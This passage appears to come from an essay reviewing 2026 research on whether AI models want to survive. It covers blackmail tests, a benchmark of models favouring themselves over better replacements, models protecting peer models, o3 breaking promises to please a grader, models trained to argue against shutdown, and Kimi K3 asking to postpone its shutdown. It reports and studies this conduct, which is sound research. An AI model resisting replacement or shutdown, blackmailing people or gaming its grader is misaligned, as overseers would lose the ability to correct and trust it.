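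The wording of the prompts may have mattered too. In the system card's test, the researchers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user who pointed to a test suggesting that self-preservation in the later study depended on one line of the prompt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the study as only weak evidence of self-preservation and identifies two other weaknesses. The models' output sometimes referred to their value to the company rather than their own interests, and because the researchers had made harm the only way to protect the goal, the models may only have been solving the problem they were given.

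### Changing only which system the model is

Unit 7 and Unit 8 could agree about everything except which of them was "I". Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues put AI models in a similar position in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They showed a model the test scores of two systems, one already in use and a slightly better one that might replace it, and asked which the company should use. They asked twice with the same scores, telling the model once that it was the system in use and once that it was the possible replacement.

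If a model cares only about which system works better, its answer shouldn't depend on which one it is. The researchers counted how often it did:

self-preservation rate = scenarios where the model says "keep" when in use and "replace" when candidate ÷ all scenarios

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 reached 61.3 per cent and a version of Grok 4 reached 77.7 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5 per cent. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, so the lower rates should be interpreted with caution. But random answers would produce the opposite reversal just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that it was extremely rare.

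The favouritism might still be role-play, since a model told that it is the candidate may argue for the candidate as a lawyer argues for a client. To check this, the researchers also asked the models to judge as outsiders. When told they were the candidate, the models usually agreed with the judgments they gave as outsiders. The most biased models departed from those judgments mainly when told they were the system in use. So the models were not just arguing equally hard for whichever side they were on, though they could have been playing a character who fears replacement.

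The researchers also added different sentences to the prompts of two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons before it answers. The table gives the self-preservation rates.

| Added to the prompt | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a further-trained version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
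| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Both versions resisted a further-trained version of themselves less than an unspecified successor. This could be because the model cared about its goal and expected the further-trained successor to share it, or because it cared about its own survival and thought of that successor as itself. For the version that reasons first, the result is also uncertain because its rate of resistance without any addition varied by about 15 percentage points between runs.

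The effect of reasoning is more informative. If the models had worked out that their goals required them to survive, more reasoning should not make them less protective of themselves. But in another model, Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 85.6 per cent when it answered directly to 41.6 per cent when it reasoned first. This looks more like a habit, since people's habits also show most clearly when they have little time to think. However, a model that reasons may also realise that it is being tested and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

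A low rate does not always show good judgement. In a test that used the names and published scores of real systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores.

In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models also acted to keep other models running, which the researchers call "peer preservation". A desire for their own survival doesn't explain this, but a goal that depended on the other model might, just as Unit 8 would protect Unit 7 for the parcel's sake. The researchers suggest that the models may instead have picked up from human writing a general aversion to harming others.

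### Changing a model's beliefs by training

A model can doubt a claim stated in its prompt, or suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the belief into the model. The researchers write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts in which the claim is true, then train the model on them. They study reward-seeking, but the method would also suit studies of survival.

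During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The grader usually rewards what users and developers want, so a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what people intend. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by training two copies of the same model on opposite claims. One copy learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that the developers prefer double ones. The other learns the reverse. They then compare how often the copies use single marks:

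gap = rate when the grader wants them and the developers don't − rate when the developers want them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. Each copy has to learn both preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often applied it to the others too.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between users, developers and a fictional European law changed little. In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the developers wanted honesty, and 9 per cent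 of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

The same documents therefore made a difference of 78 percentage points to the late version and only 16 to the early one. A Humean can say that training had strengthened something like a desire to please the grader, and that the new belief was about how to do so. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that the late version had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the rise. Their measure doesn't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

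Experimenters could study survival in the same way. They could train one copy of a model to believe that its successor will continue its work well, and another to believe that its successor will abandon it. They could then announce the same replacement to both. If the model's resistance comes from its goal, the second copy should resist more. If the model wants to survive for its own sake, the first copy should resist as well. Claude Opus 4 dismissed the belief about its successor as unverifiable, but the first copy would be less likely to do so because its belief would come from training.

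### Stories, training and instinct

Anthropic's researchers have since traced most of the blackmail to how the model interpreted its situation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think that Claude 4 treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when it had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned about AI behavior from text earlier in its training.

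Researchers tested this by training models on stories that showed AI systems behaving well but were not specifically about blackmail. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name should make no difference to a system that is only working out how to achieve its goal. The effect of the name is better evidence of role-play than the effect of the stories, because stories about good behaviour might also change what a model values.

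Even if the model was playing a role, it may have wanted to survive. On the action-based theory of desire, if a model keeps choosing whatever it thinks will keep it running, then it wants to keep running, at least for as long as it plays the role. The role-play explanation is about where the desire came from and how easily it will disappear.

Training can also produce self-protective behaviour directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from examples to argue against their own shutdown by mentioning unfinished work and the knowledge they would lose. They did the same in new scenarios. So when a model says it has to stay on for the sake of its work, it may have learned to talk this way rather than reasoned from a goal.

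The effects of training against self-protective behaviour can also be narrow. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on scenarios like the blackmail test, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model that scores well on a familiar test may therefore have learned only a habit of behaving well in similar scenarios.

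Another experiment comes closer to showing a belief create a desire. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that James Chua and colleagues trained models on text containing claims to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a wish for lasting memory, neither of which appeared in the training text. Perhaps they came to believe that they were conscious, and this belief made them want to go on existing. But human writing is full of conscious characters who don't want to die, so the models may have learned to claim consciousness and to express a wish to survive together, as parts of one character. Sinhababu could accept either explanation, because his theory is about what humans can come to want by reasoning, and these models changed through training. The models also remained cooperative on practical tasks, so on the action-based theory their expressions of sadness are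 weak evidence of a desire.

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that we should not expect AI systems to develop an instinct for self-preservation unless we let them evolve through blind natural selection. He compares AI development to domesticating animals, because developers choose which systems to keep and copy, and they favour friendly and obedient ones. This is a good reason to doubt that models have an inborn fear of death like ours, and the low rates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are consistent with his argument.

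The comparison is less reassuring about derived survival states. Developers also favour systems that finish their work, and a system that wants to finish its work can work out that it must stay on to do so, even without a survival instinct. When Kimi K3 asked to postpone its shutdown, it gave the reason that it had not yet submitted a fix.
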